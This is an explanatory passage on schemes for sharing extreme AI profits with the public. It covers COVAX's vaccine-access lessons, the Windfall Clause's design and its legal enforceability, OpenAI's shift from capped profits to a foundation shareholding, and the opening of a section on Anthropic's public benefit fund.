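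Sharing know-how also benefits the country with the factory first, as India's export halt showed. Licensing only one manufacturer in the developing world can leave every other developing country dependent on that manufacturer's government. Licensing several manufacturers in different countries would be safer, though slower and more expensive to set up.

Critics said that COVAX should have made technology transfer a condition of its purchases. Cooper and colleagues doubt that it had the leverage, since companies could already sell everything they made to richer buyers. Funders had more leverage in early 2020, when developers still needed money for trials. Oxford had even more, because it owned the vaccine and could have insisted on several licensed makers before it signed.

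### COVAX's defence

COVAX's supporters point out that poorer countries usually wait years for a new vaccine. The first international COVAX delivery reached Ghana on 24 February 2021, less than three months after rich countries began vaccinating, and 42 days later COVAX had supplied 100 countries. It eventually provided nearly 2 billion doses, almost 90% of them to lower-income economies, according to Gavi's *What was the COVAX Facility?*. In 2021 low-income countries got 79% of their doses through COVAX. Without it, some of these countries would probably have had almost no vaccine that year.

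COVAX's partners credit it with averting about 2.7 million deaths in lower-income countries. Estimates like this come from models that compare the deaths that occurred with those expected if nobody had been vaccinated. The estimates depend on uncertain death counts from countries with poor records and on assumptions about what governments would have done without COVAX. Some governments would have bought vaccines elsewhere, later or at a higher price.

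Watson and colleagues (2022), whose modelling Cooper and colleagues summarise, estimated that vaccines from all sources averted 7.4 million of 17.9 million deaths in the 92 countries in 2021, or 41%, compared with 63% worldwide. COVAX did not avert all 7.4 million deaths, partly because the 92 countries include India, which relied mainly on its own manufacturers.

By the same model's estimate, vaccines would have averted about 45% more deaths in low-income countries if every one of those countries had reached COVAX's goal of vaccinating 20% of its people by the end of 2021. Late doses were not the only cause of this shortfall. By December COVAX had delivered enough to give 22% of people in low-income countries a first dose, but only 9% had received one from any source. Some countries lacked staff, refrigerators or public demand, and many doses had arrived too late in the year, or too close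 to expiry, for health workers to use them in time.

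## The Windfall Clause: a contract to give away extreme AI profits

The Windfall Clause would oblige an AI developer to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous. The developer would sign it long before owing anything, perhaps decades before, whereas the Covid-19 vaccine contracts covered doses due within a year or two. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) produced the first detailed design for such a contract in *The Windfall Clause*. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of an Oxford University institute, and OpenAI was among their funders.

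Firms would join voluntarily, but once they signed, the promise should bind them like any other contract. The other party would be a "distributor", a body that receives the money and spends it for people around the world. Such a contract is much more definite than a mission statement. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic claiming to benefit humanity, but none of the quoted statements includes an amount or a date.

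O'Keefe and colleagues suggest treating a firm's profits as a windfall when they reach 1% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. They chose a share of world output instead of a dollar amount because AI might make the economy grow much faster, and a profit that looks huge today could then be fairly ordinary.

### What a firm would owe

A windfall function sets how much a firm must give away at each level of profit. The 2020 proposal includes an example that works like income tax brackets.

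| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that the firm gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Profit means the whole group's income before tax, from any source. Nobody has to work out how much of it came from AI, so the clause avoids the tracing problem that weakened the contracts on genetic resources. Each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket, so a firm's payment doesn't jump when it crosses a threshold. Small early payments in the 1% bracket would give the distributor practice and make it harder for the firm to argue later that it never meant to be bound.

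When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, Saudi Aramco was the only company in the second bracket, and Apple's profits were about 0.06% of world output. The chipmaker Nvidia has since passed the threshold. It earned $65.3 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), or $261.2 billion a year at that rate. If world output is about $120 trillion, the threshold is $120 billion, and Nvidia's annual profit would exceed it by $141.2 billion. At 1% of the excess, Nvidia would owe $1.4 billion a year, which is 0.5% of its profit and one-twentieth of what it returned to shareholders in that quarter.

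The result holds without annualising an exceptional quarter. Nvidia reported net income of $58.3 billion and $59.7 billion for the two previous quarters, so it passed $120 billion well within nine months. These figures are after tax, but the clause would count profit before tax, so the payment would probably be somewhat larger. Nvidia sells chips, not AI models, and may not be the kind of firm the proposal was meant for, but its profits show how little a firm would owe under the schedule at today's profit levels.

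A firm would enter the 20% bracket at $1.2 trillion in annual profit, 4.6 times Nvidia's current rate. Nvidia's quarterly profit roughly doubled in the past year, and two more doublings would take it most of the way to that threshold. Such growth may not continue, but the bracket looks much less remote than it did in 2020.

Now take an extreme case, a firm that earns $18 trillion a year, or 15% of world output:

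- On the first $120 billion it owes nothing.
- On the next $1.08 trillion it owes 1%, or $10.8 billion.
- On the next $10.8 trillion it owes 20%, or $2.16 trillion.
- On the last $6 trillion it owes 50%, or $3 trillion.

The total is $5.17 trillion, about $630 for every person in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues found it hard to imagine any firm ever earning more than 10% of world output.

| Annual profit | Share of world output | Amount owed | Share of profit owed |
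|---|---|---|---|
| $261 billion (Nvidia, annualised) | 0.22% | $1.4 billion | 0.5% |
| $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion | 0.9% |
| $2.4 trillion | 2% | $251 billion | 10% |
| $18 trillion | 15% | $5.17 trillion | 29% |

The total owed under the schedule depends heavily on how many firms share the gains. If ten developers each earned profits equal to 0.9% of world output, they would owe $96 billion in total. A single developer with the same total profit would owe $1.93 trillion, twenty times as much. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause for a world in which a few firms capture most of the wealth, and they say that other outcomes need other policies. But ten very rich firms could still leave most people with little, and those firms would owe only a small share of their profits under the clause.

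### May directors sign?

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must act in the company's best interests. A shareholder might complain that directors who signed the clause had given away a fortune. Delaware courts usually defer to directors' business decisions, but they also expect donations to be "reasonable". As a rough guide, they look to the federal tax code, which lets a company deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income. In the only Delaware case on this point, the court approved a settlement that included a gift to a museum. One side valued the gift at 7% of the company's net income and the other at 15% to 17%, and the court did not decide who was right.

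A firm in the extreme case would give away 29%. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the decision by its likely cost at the time the directors made it. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million. He made $5.3 billion from them in 2012 and 2013, which would have been absurd pay for running a small start-up, but the options were worth far less when Facebook granted them.

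They also put a number on the clause. Suppose a firm in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. On a forecast of world output for that year, it would owe $488 billion annually. Discounted at 10% a year and multiplied by the 1% chance, the promise costs $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. (The calculation takes 10% off for each year of waiting. The more usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives $1.08 billion, which a very large company could still afford.)

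The cost rises quickly as the windfall comes closer. If a developer had a 10% chance of owing the same $488 billion a year, starting in ten years, the promise would cost it $207 billion today. Its directors would find it much harder to describe that as ordinary philanthropy. The legal argument is therefore strongest for the firms that are least likely to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated this and called the project time-sensitive, because a firm with a clear prospect of a windfall has more to lose by signing.

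Some developers have more freedom to adopt the clause. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Its certificate of incorporation, which Lévesque quotes, commits it to developing AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its directors could defend the clause as serving that purpose, even if it were expensive.

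A shareholder might also wait and sue when the first large payment fell due. Delaware judges consider how an order would affect innocent third parties. In a 2012 dispute over the sale of the energy company El Paso, the judge thought the objecting shareholders would probably win. He still refused to rewrite the deal, because the buyer had never agreed to the new terms. O'Keefe and colleagues expect a court to protect the distributor in the same way, though they warn that judges may depart from precedent for such an unusual contract.

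English law gives directors even more discretion. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a legal analysis of the clause, points out that English courts overrule a board only if it acted in bad faith or made a decision so unreasonable that no reasonable director could have agreed to it.

### Why would a firm want to?

O'Keefe and colleagues expect a signatory to gain goodwill from customers, attract researchers who care about the social effects of their work, and face less hostility from governments. These benefits would begin when the firm signed, while the costs would come much later, if at all. They cite a study in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. That difference seems far too large to be due to reputation alone, since the firms probably differ in many other ways.

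At least one company has made a similar offer out of fear of governments. Union Minière, a Belgian company, made huge profits from the Congolese uranium that went into the first atomic bombs. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor declined because he didn't want to draw attention to how much the company had made.

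O'Keefe and colleagues give two reasons why a promise that costs shareholders so little could still be worth much to the public. The first is that shareholders discount distant costs heavily, whereas society shouldn't discount a lasting concentration of wealth and power in the same way. The second is that the clause could reassure people even if no windfall ever came. The first reason is a good one, but the second holds only if people believe that the firm would pay.

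Later work suggests safety as another motive. Bova and colleagues added the clause to a model of an AI race in which firms can develop faster by taking less care, and a disaster wipes out the gains for everyone. The leader's chance of avoiding disaster equals its lead divided by the firms' "enmity", which measures how bad they think it is for a rival to win. If enmity is 0.8, firms consider a rival's victory 80% as bad as a disaster, and a leader with a lead of 0.2 has a 25% chance of avoiding disaster.

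Suppose all the firms now pledge half of the prize to good causes, and value each dollar spent on those causes at 80% of a dollar they keep. Losing hurts less, because the winner keeps less and the loser likes some of what the winner pays for. Enmity falls to about 0.44, and the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 45%. If a safe victory without a pledge is worth 1, the clause raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.25 to about 0.41 and a loser's from 0.05 to about 0.23.

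Bova and colleagues also found that firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead. This doesn't show that the winner would pay, because the finding compares races with and without the clause, and a firm that has already won can only lose money by honouring it. The result also requires firms to care about the causes the money would fund. If they don't, a pledge of half the prize does nothing for safety.

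In this version, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. This protects signatories from giving rivals an advantage, but it lets a single holdout, perhaps in another country, block the clause for everyone.

Coordinating signatures may also be risky under competition law. *England & Wales & Windfalls* warns that if British developers publicly urged each other to sign, the regulator might treat this as a prohibited arrangement. The contracts would then be void, and the firms could be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. A developer that had just made a windfall might gladly pay a one-off fine to escape the clause. Such a ruling is unlikely, according to the paper, which suggests asking the regulator for an opinion beforehand.

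### What can a court do about a breach?

Making the promise binding is the easier part. American courts have often enforced promises to charities even when the charity gave little or nothing in return. New York and California, however, require the charity to have acted on the promise, for example by setting up an organisation to distribute the money. In England the firm can sign a deed, which is binding even if the other side gives nothing in return.

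If a firm has already made its windfall and refuses to pay, its accounts show roughly what it owes and a court can order it to pay. Enforcement is much harder if the firm breaks the contract earlier, for example by secretly selling its technology before the technology makes money. English courts award damages for losses that were "not unlikely" when the parties signed, and ignore chances that amount to "remote speculation". The distributor would have to persuade a judge that an unfinished AI system might one day earn more than 1% of world output, and the firm would hold most of the evidence.

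The firm could also use the argument for signing against the distributor. Its directors were allowed to sign because a windfall was so unlikely, and its lawyers would say that the distributor has therefore lost almost nothing.

Specific performance, a court order making the firm keep its promise, would be better, but judges don't have to grant it. They normally grant it only when money can't make up for the breach. Because the clause promises money, a judge might decide that damages are adequate and then set them very low. English courts will also refuse such an order if the distributor gave nothing in return for the promise, or if the order would force the firm to break a contract with an innocent third party.

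Drafters can make the promise a little easier to enforce. The distributor could pay a small sum or provide a service in return for it. The contract could call for specific performance, though English judges dislike having their discretion limited. The parties could let a panel of experts value the loss, but the firm would want sceptics on the panel. They could agree that a windfall is not "remote speculation", but a court might treat the resulting damages as a penalty and strike the term out. *England & Wales & Windfalls* says the remedies problem could make the contract "practically unenforceable".

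Even a firm with an undeniable windfall may gain by refusing to pay, since ordinary damages would only make it pay what it already owed. If the firm that owes $251 billion has a 40% chance of winning in court, refusing saves it roughly $100 billion on average, before legal fees and any loss of reputation.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making the firm pay the distributor's legal fees and give the distributor access to any AI that would help the firm in the lawsuit. These measures would make the lawsuit fairer but would not make the penalty much larger than the debt. O'Keefe and colleagues also acknowledge that a firm this powerful might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers, which no contract can prevent.

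### Selling the technology to a firm that never signed

O'Keefe and colleagues think a signatory would have little reason to sell its most valuable AI to a company that isn't bound by the clause. The sale price counts as profit, so the seller would owe a share of it under the clause. The seller's shareholders would lose money on the sale unless the buyer paid at least what the technology is worth before deducting payments under the clause.

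This works only if the price reflects the technology's real value. Suppose outsiders value a business unit at $50 billion, but the firm's main shareholder has seen the latest results and thinks the unit will soon earn $2.4 trillion a year. The firm transfers the unit to a new company in exchange for that company's shares, then distributes those shares to its own shareholders. If the firm has no other profits, the $50 billion falls below the first threshold and the firm owes nothing. The same people now own the new company, which never signed the clause, and they avoid paying $251 billion a year.

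The clause can cover subsidiaries and the parent company, as O'Keefe and colleagues recommend, which also deals with the simplest kinds of profit shifting. But the new company in this example would be neither. Courts can disregard a sham company, and they can reverse a transfer made at too low a price in order to cheat creditors. The distributor would still have to prove that the price was too low and that the firm knew it. An outside buyer that had acted in good faith would probably keep the technology.

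American contract law implies a duty of good faith into every contract, and a firm that emptied itself of assets to avoid paying would probably breach it. English judges rarely imply this duty, and they tend to read even explicit good-faith terms narrowly. *England & Wales & Windfalls* describes a case in which the Court of Appeal limited such a term to two specific parts of a contract.

The solution is partly to write specific prohibitions into the contract, such as a ban on transferring any AI technology without first notifying the distributor, so that the distributor has time to ask a court to block the sale. The parties can also choose another country's law, even if the developer is British. But other common law countries have broadly similar rules on damages and specific performance, so moving the contract out of England would strengthen good-faith obligations more than it would improve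 remedies.

### Would paying in shares work better?

O'Keefe and colleagues also considered a clause under which the firm would pay in its own shares. The firm might issue new shares to the distributor when profits reached the threshold, or give the distributor bonds that turn into shares at that point. A court would be more willing to order a firm to hand over shares if the distributor couldn't buy the same thing elsewhere. English judges often regard shares in private companies as unique in this way, but anyone can buy ordinary shares in a listed company. Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public, and a listed developer would have to promise a special class of shares to keep this advantage.

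The timing of the transfer matters more than the form of payment. A firm that owes shares only after a windfall can still refuse to issue them, or move its technology out of the firm beforehand so that it never earns the windfall itself.

A distributor that already holds shares is protected even against such a transfer. If it owned 10% of the firm in the previous example, it would receive 10% of the new company's shares, so it wouldn't need to prove what the technology was worth or what anyone had intended. As a shareholder, it could also sue directors who breached their duties to it.

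The disadvantage for the firm is that it has to give something up immediately. A 10% stake would entitle the distributor to $26 billion of Nvidia's annualised profit, compared with $1.4 billion under the windfall function. If a firm's profit reached 2% of world output, the two would yield about the same. In the extreme case, the stake would yield $1.8 trillion and the function $5.17 trillion. A fixed stake is more expensive for the firm in ordinary times and less generous if one firm takes over much of the economy. A stake that increased with the firm's success would be closer to the function, but the firm would have to keep its promise at each increase.

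Issuing shares can require shareholders' consent. Under the default rules in England, 75% must agree before a company can create a new class of shares, or issue shares for cash without first offering them to existing shareholders. Google DeepMind could easily get this consent because it has a single owner, Alphabet. But Alphabet could decide how much of the group's profit DeepMind reported, so shares in Alphabet would be much safer.

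Shares also seem to solve a problem with investors, who might prefer to invest in a rival that hadn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues propose letting the firm sell new investors preferred shares, which would be paid before the distributor's. That would help the firm raise money, but the more preferred shares it sold, the more claims would be paid before the distributor's. The distributor couldn't vote against these sales, because they recommend giving it non-voting shares to avoid certain legal problems. The contract would need to limit how many preferred shares the firm could issue and on what terms.

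### No known signatories

No AI developer is known to have signed a Windfall Clause. The design is also unfinished. O'Keefe and colleagues offered their schedule only as an illustration and said they were not very confident that firms should adopt the clause. *England & Wales & Windfalls* was part of a project to study seven legal systems, which its author shelved in 2023.

Governments could tax the windfall instead, and O'Keefe and colleagues would welcome that. But they thought the clause might be easier to achieve, because it needs only the firms' agreement. They also thought it would do more for people in other countries, since a government spends most of its tax revenue at home. *Democratising AI* (2023) calls the clause a "middle-ground approach". An earlier, shorter paper, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), suggested that the clause could release firms from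 their duty if the clause and taxes together became too heavy. A firm might then lobby for a national tax to replace its global obligation, so the 2020 version suggests letting an independent body decide whether a tax is good enough to replace the clause.

Developers have so far preferred to design their own schemes. In October 2026 Anthropic said that it would commit 5% of its shares to a fund if its stockholders approved, and that the stake could rise "as the company grows". Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) report in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has settled how its plans would work, how transparent they would be, or who would choose the beneficiaries.

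## OpenAI: from capped profits to a foundation's shareholding

In 2019, OpenAI made a promise much like the Windfall Clause. Its investors accepted limits on their returns, and any profit above those limits would belong to a nonprofit whose mission was to benefit humanity. In 2025, the nonprofit gave up that claim in exchange for shares.

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others launched OpenAI as a nonprofit in late 2015 with an announced $1 billion in seed funding, according to Vice. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. The mission set no amount or date for sharing the gains. But a nonprofit has no owners, so while OpenAI was only a nonprofit, nobody could lawfully keep its profits for themselves.

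### How the cap worked

By 2019 OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. It created a for-profit company, controlled by the nonprofit, that OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a limit, and the nonprofit would own any returns above it. For first-round investors, the limit was 100 times their investment.

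An investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive up to $1 billion, as TechCrunch calculated at the time. If the stake would have paid $4 billion without a cap, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $3 billion. If it would have paid $800 million, the investor would keep it all. The cap worked like a windfall function with a rate of 0% up to the limit and 100% above it, whereas the top rate in the Windfall Clause's example is 50%.

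This was a much firmer promise than the original mission. Investors and employees signed agreements that put OpenAI's charter, its statement of principles, ahead of their returns. Only directors with no financial stake in the company could vote on payouts. OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to its investors and staff.

But outsiders couldn't tell how much the promise was worth, because OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each investor and didn't publish the details. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online post that collects what was publicly known, notes that Altman said in 2021 that the cap was down to "single digits", apparently for new investments. Press reports in 2023 said that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, an increase OpenAI hadn't acknowledged. At that rate, the $1 billion limit in the example would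 reach $4.3 billion after eight years, so the investor would keep the whole $4 billion.

The promise was also weak on the last of the five questions, who can change the terms. The nonprofit was owed the excess, so its board could agree to give it up. OpenAI had warned in 2019 that it might "update our implementation as the world changes".

### Shares, a warrant and control of the board

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to free the company from the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would keep a minority stake, reportedly worth about $30 billion, and run charitable projects. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced instead that the nonprofit would stay in control but the profit cap would go. In a letter that OpenAI (2025) published, Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not "in a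 world of many great AGI companies".

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed the recapitalisation, which exchanged the old ownership claims for new ones. The for-profit company became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received a 26% stake worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. All now own ordinary shares with no limit on returns.

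The Foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to buy shares later at a set price. It pays off if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the further the price is above that level, the more shares the Foundation gets. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. If it covered 10% of the company and the price rose twentyfold, the Foundation could buy shares at half their market value. If OpenAI were then worth $10 trillion, the Foundation would gain about $500 billion. But the warrant might be worthless if the price peaked in 2035 and fell back by 2040.

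The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares that only it holds. As long as it keeps them, it appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The company needs the Foundation's approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or merge with another firm. This blocks the easiest way to escape the Windfall Clause, which is to move the technology to a company that never signed it.

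The Foundation's 26% stake can shrink as the company issues new shares, though that needn't cost the Foundation anything. If the company is worth $500 billion and sells $50 billion of new shares at a fair price, the Foundation's stake falls to 23.6% of a company worth $550 billion, which is still $130 billion. The Foundation would lose money if the company sold shares below a fair price.

### Comparing the old and new terms

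Without the caps, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate exactly what the nonprofit gave up. An example can still show what the answer depends on. It compares a company worth $500 billion, as in October 2025, with one worth ten times as much, on these assumptions:

- The company's value is everything it will ever pay its owners, in today's money, and is the same with or without the cap.
- Under the old terms, the nonprofit gets 2% until investors and staff have received $1 trillion between them, and everything after that. The 2% is a figure from 2023 press reports. The $1 trillion is a guess, equivalent to $50 billion of investment with an average cap of 20 times.
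- Under the new terms, the Foundation keeps its full 26%. The warrant pays nothing even at the higher value, because the share price has risen exactly tenfold and no further.

| What the nonprofit receives | Company worth $500 billion | Company worth $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Old terms, caps totalling $1 trillion | $10 billion | $4 trillion |
| Old terms, caps totalling $4.3 trillion | $10 billion | $700 billion |
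| New terms, 26% | $130 billion | $1.3 trillion |

With caps of $1 trillion, the new terms are much better for the nonprofit at the lower value and much worse at the higher one. The old terms become better once the company is worth more than about $1.35 trillion. If the caps had risen by 20% a year for eight years before anyone was paid, as in the middle row, the new terms would be better at both values.

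Critics think the nonprofit gave up far too much. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, argues that the nonprofit had held most of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a campaign led by a former OpenAI employee and several advocacy groups, is more cautious. It calls the exchange a loss for the public unless the stake and warrant together match the expected value of the nonprofit's old claim on profits, which it considers unlikely. The campaigners also worry that the warrant, which pays only if the company grows enormously within a fixed time, gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed over caution.

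OpenAI argues that the nonprofit now owns a large part of a company that can raise more money. Altman wrote that serving everyone would take hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps trillions. Investors in the previous two rounds could also reportedly reclaim $26.6 billion plus interest if OpenAI didn't shed its nonprofit controls by certain deadlines (Obsolete, *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*). Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, added that the nonprofit would have "major resources before AGI arrives" (*Built to benefit everyone*, 2025). This is a real advantage, because under the cap the nonprofit would have had to wait until investors had taken their full returns.

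Better funding could make up for the nonprofit's smaller claim if it made OpenAI's success much more likely. Suppose OpenAI will end up worth either $5 trillion or $500 billion, and the caps total $1 trillion. If OpenAI had a 5% chance of reaching the higher value with the cap, removing the cap would only have to raise that chance to about 7% for the nonprofit to break even. If the chance was already 20%, it would have to rise to about 58%. The exchange was therefore probably good for the public if OpenAI was unlikely to succeed on the scale its founders had described, and poor if that success was already likely.

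Altman's point about competition is weaker than it looks. If many companies share the market, OpenAI is less likely to earn profits above the cap, so the nonprofit loses less by giving up its claim to them. But first-round investors would then also gain little from removing the cap. Later investors had more to gain because their caps were much lower.

### The attorneys general's conditions

The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum with OpenAI that set out the terms for not opposing the exchange. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists similar commitments.

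Most of them concern control and safety. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation's board can stop the release of a model. On everything else, including prices, lobbying and dividends, the directors may weigh the mission against profit, as in any public benefit corporation.

The company must report publicly on its progress at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet California's officials every quarter. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a reduction in its own special rights. The attorney general can hire experts to review the change at the Foundation's expense. The notice requirement doesn't give the attorney general a veto, so an attorney general who objected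 would probably have to go to court. Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

Few of the conditions concern money. California relied on OpenAI's assurance that the exchange was financially fair or reasonable for the nonprofit, and Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse it. Neither state announced what the nonprofit's old claim had been worth. California's memorandum sets no minimum for the Foundation's future stake and no schedule for giving the money away.

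The firmest economic term requires the company to let the Foundation use its models, research and staff without charge, as far as the Foundation reasonably needs them for its mission. The Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable, and the company can't end the arrangement without the Foundation's consent.

However, when the deal closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. If the company breaks a promise to the Foundation, the directors who should object may be the ones who approved the breach. The memorandum requires annual training on their separate duties, but this doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

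A second Foundation director had to be off the company's board within a year. The OpenAI Foundation says the safety researcher Paul Christiano joined its board in September 2026. His appointment would satisfy Delaware's version of this condition if he does not also serve on the company's board. California's slightly stricter version requires someone who was already a director in October 2025.

Other shareholders also have some power over the board. A two-thirds vote can remove a director, though the other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. They held 74% of the shares at closing, so to reach two-thirds without the Foundation, holders of about nine-tenths of those shares would have to vote together. The Foundation would then appoint the replacements.

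Formal control may matter less in a crisis. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). It did try once, in November 2023, when the board fired Altman, but the board took him back after nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried says the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted, since Altman stayed and the directors most concerned about safety left.

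Fried also wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to loosen the agreement before it sells shares to the public. California's memorandum can end only if both OpenAI and the attorney general consent in writing, but the attorney general could consent without asking anyone else.

### Who could object?

The nonprofit's directors could have refused the exchange, but they approved it unanimously after taking advice from independent financial advisers. Investors had leverage because OpenAI needed their money and some could reportedly ask for it back. Nobody who was supposed to benefit from the excess profits had comparable power.

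Delaware law gives that role to the state's attorney general, who represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", so Kathy Jennings, elected by a state of about a million people, was negotiating for eight billion. She began her review in October 2024 and worked on it for a year with her California counterpart, Rob Bonta. They got a much better deal than OpenAI had first offered. Both could have gone to court, but they had reasons to compromise. A lawsuit might have taken years, and California's memorandum mentions the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings to the state.

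Former employees and charities had no vote, and members of the public generally can't sue over how a charity uses its assets, so they wrote to the attorneys general instead. Not For Private Gain published an open letter in April 2025 and another in May, and a separate coalition, EyesOnOpenAI, also campaigned. OpenAI said it kept the nonprofit in control after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general. The campaigns probably helped, though it is hard to know how much, because the attorneys general were already investigating. The campaigners called the final deal a "substantial improvement" on the original proposal but said it was still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

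Musk, who had left the nonprofit's board in 2018, did get into court with a lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman over the move away from the organization's original purpose. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) describes it as a $150 billion case. A federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026.

The verdict left the new structure in place but didn't settle whether a 26% stake was fair compensation for the nonprofit's claim. Musk was also an unusual advocate for the public. He could afford a very expensive lawsuit and owned a competing AI business that might have gained from OpenAI's defeat. Someone connected to OpenAI only as a member of the public would have had neither his resources nor his history with the company.

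### What the Foundation has promised and paid

The Foundation already owns its shares, but this doesn't oblige it to spend anything. The public now depends on the Foundation to sell some shares or collect dividends, and then give the money away.

In October 2025 the Foundation committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", which covers protection against risks from AI. Taylor didn't say over what period it would spend the money. The Foundation would have to sell about a fifth of its stake to raise that much at the price in that month's deal.

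The Foundation's giving started small. In 2024 the nonprofit had one employee and made $7.6 million in grants, according to OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, the annual form that American charities file. In December 2025 the Foundation announced $40.5 million for 208 American nonprofits. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) called this the Foundation's largest outside commitment until then. Its grants for all of 2025 came to about $41 million.

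| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Value of the Foundation's shares, end of 2025 | $140.2 billion |
| Value of its rights to further shares, end of 2025 | $26.8 billion |
| Long-term commitment, with no end date | $25 billion |
| Spending expected in the year from March 2026 | At least $1 billion |
| Community grants announced in October 2026 | $50 million |
| Grants made in 2025 | $41 million |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives the values of the shares and rights. The Foundation's grants in 2025 were about 0.03% of the value of the shares. This comparison is harsh because the Foundation received the shares only in late October and had hardly any staff.

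The plan for 2026 is a better test. Taylor's *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* said in March that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in disease research, the economic effects of AI, AI resilience and community programmes. This would be a very large sum for a new grant-maker, and the Foundation might waste a lot of money if it tried to spend much more in its first year. But it is only 0.7% of the value of the Foundation's shares, and at $1 billion a year the $25 billion commitment would take 25 years to fulfil.

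American law doesn't force the OpenAI Foundation to give money away faster. Private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which would be $7 billion on the Foundation's shares. But Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains that it still qualifies as a public charity, which is exempt from that rule. An attorney general could still object if the directors neglected the mission, but proving that they had been too slow would be much harder than proving that they had missed a 5% target.

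Both rounds of community grants went to organisations in the United States. The second round, in October 2026, gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, D.C., according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). The Foundation has also announced work on AI forecasting for smallholder farmers and says it wants to help communities worldwide. OpenAI has separately proposed a public wealth fund, but that would depend on governments.

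Charities and campaigners worry that the Foundation will favour projects that help the company. Not For Private Gain gives the example of responding to unemployment by paying for courses on using OpenAI's ChatGPT. It also warns that the Foundation may avoid safety research that could expose problems in OpenAI's models. The community grants count in the Foundation's favour, because recipients can spend the money as they like and don't have to use OpenAI's products. But an OpenAI co-founder runs the resilience programme and a former OpenAI vice-president leads the work with charities, though the head of disease research came from an outside grant-maker.

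The Foundation announces its larger programmes on its website, and its annual tax returns add totals for grants, assets and pay. The returns arrive late and can omit the most important information. The return for 2024 listed assets of $14.7 million, although investors had valued the company at $157 billion that October and the nonprofit still had its claim to profits above the cap. Altman signed the return on 17 November 2025, almost three weeks after the nonprofit exchanged that claim for shares. If the return for 2026 takes as long, it will appear in November 2027, about eight months after the end of the 12-month period in which the Foundation expected to spend its first $1 billion.

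## Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund and its founders' pledges

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has set aside shares for the public in the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which it owns. The OpenAI Foundation also holds shares for the public, but it is legally separate from the company that issued them. Anthropic announced its fund on 18 October 2026, a month before its shares began trading on the stock market. The public was reacting more and more negatively to AI, as Rao (2026) noted in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, so Anthropic had reason to want goodwill.

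### From the announcement to the share sale

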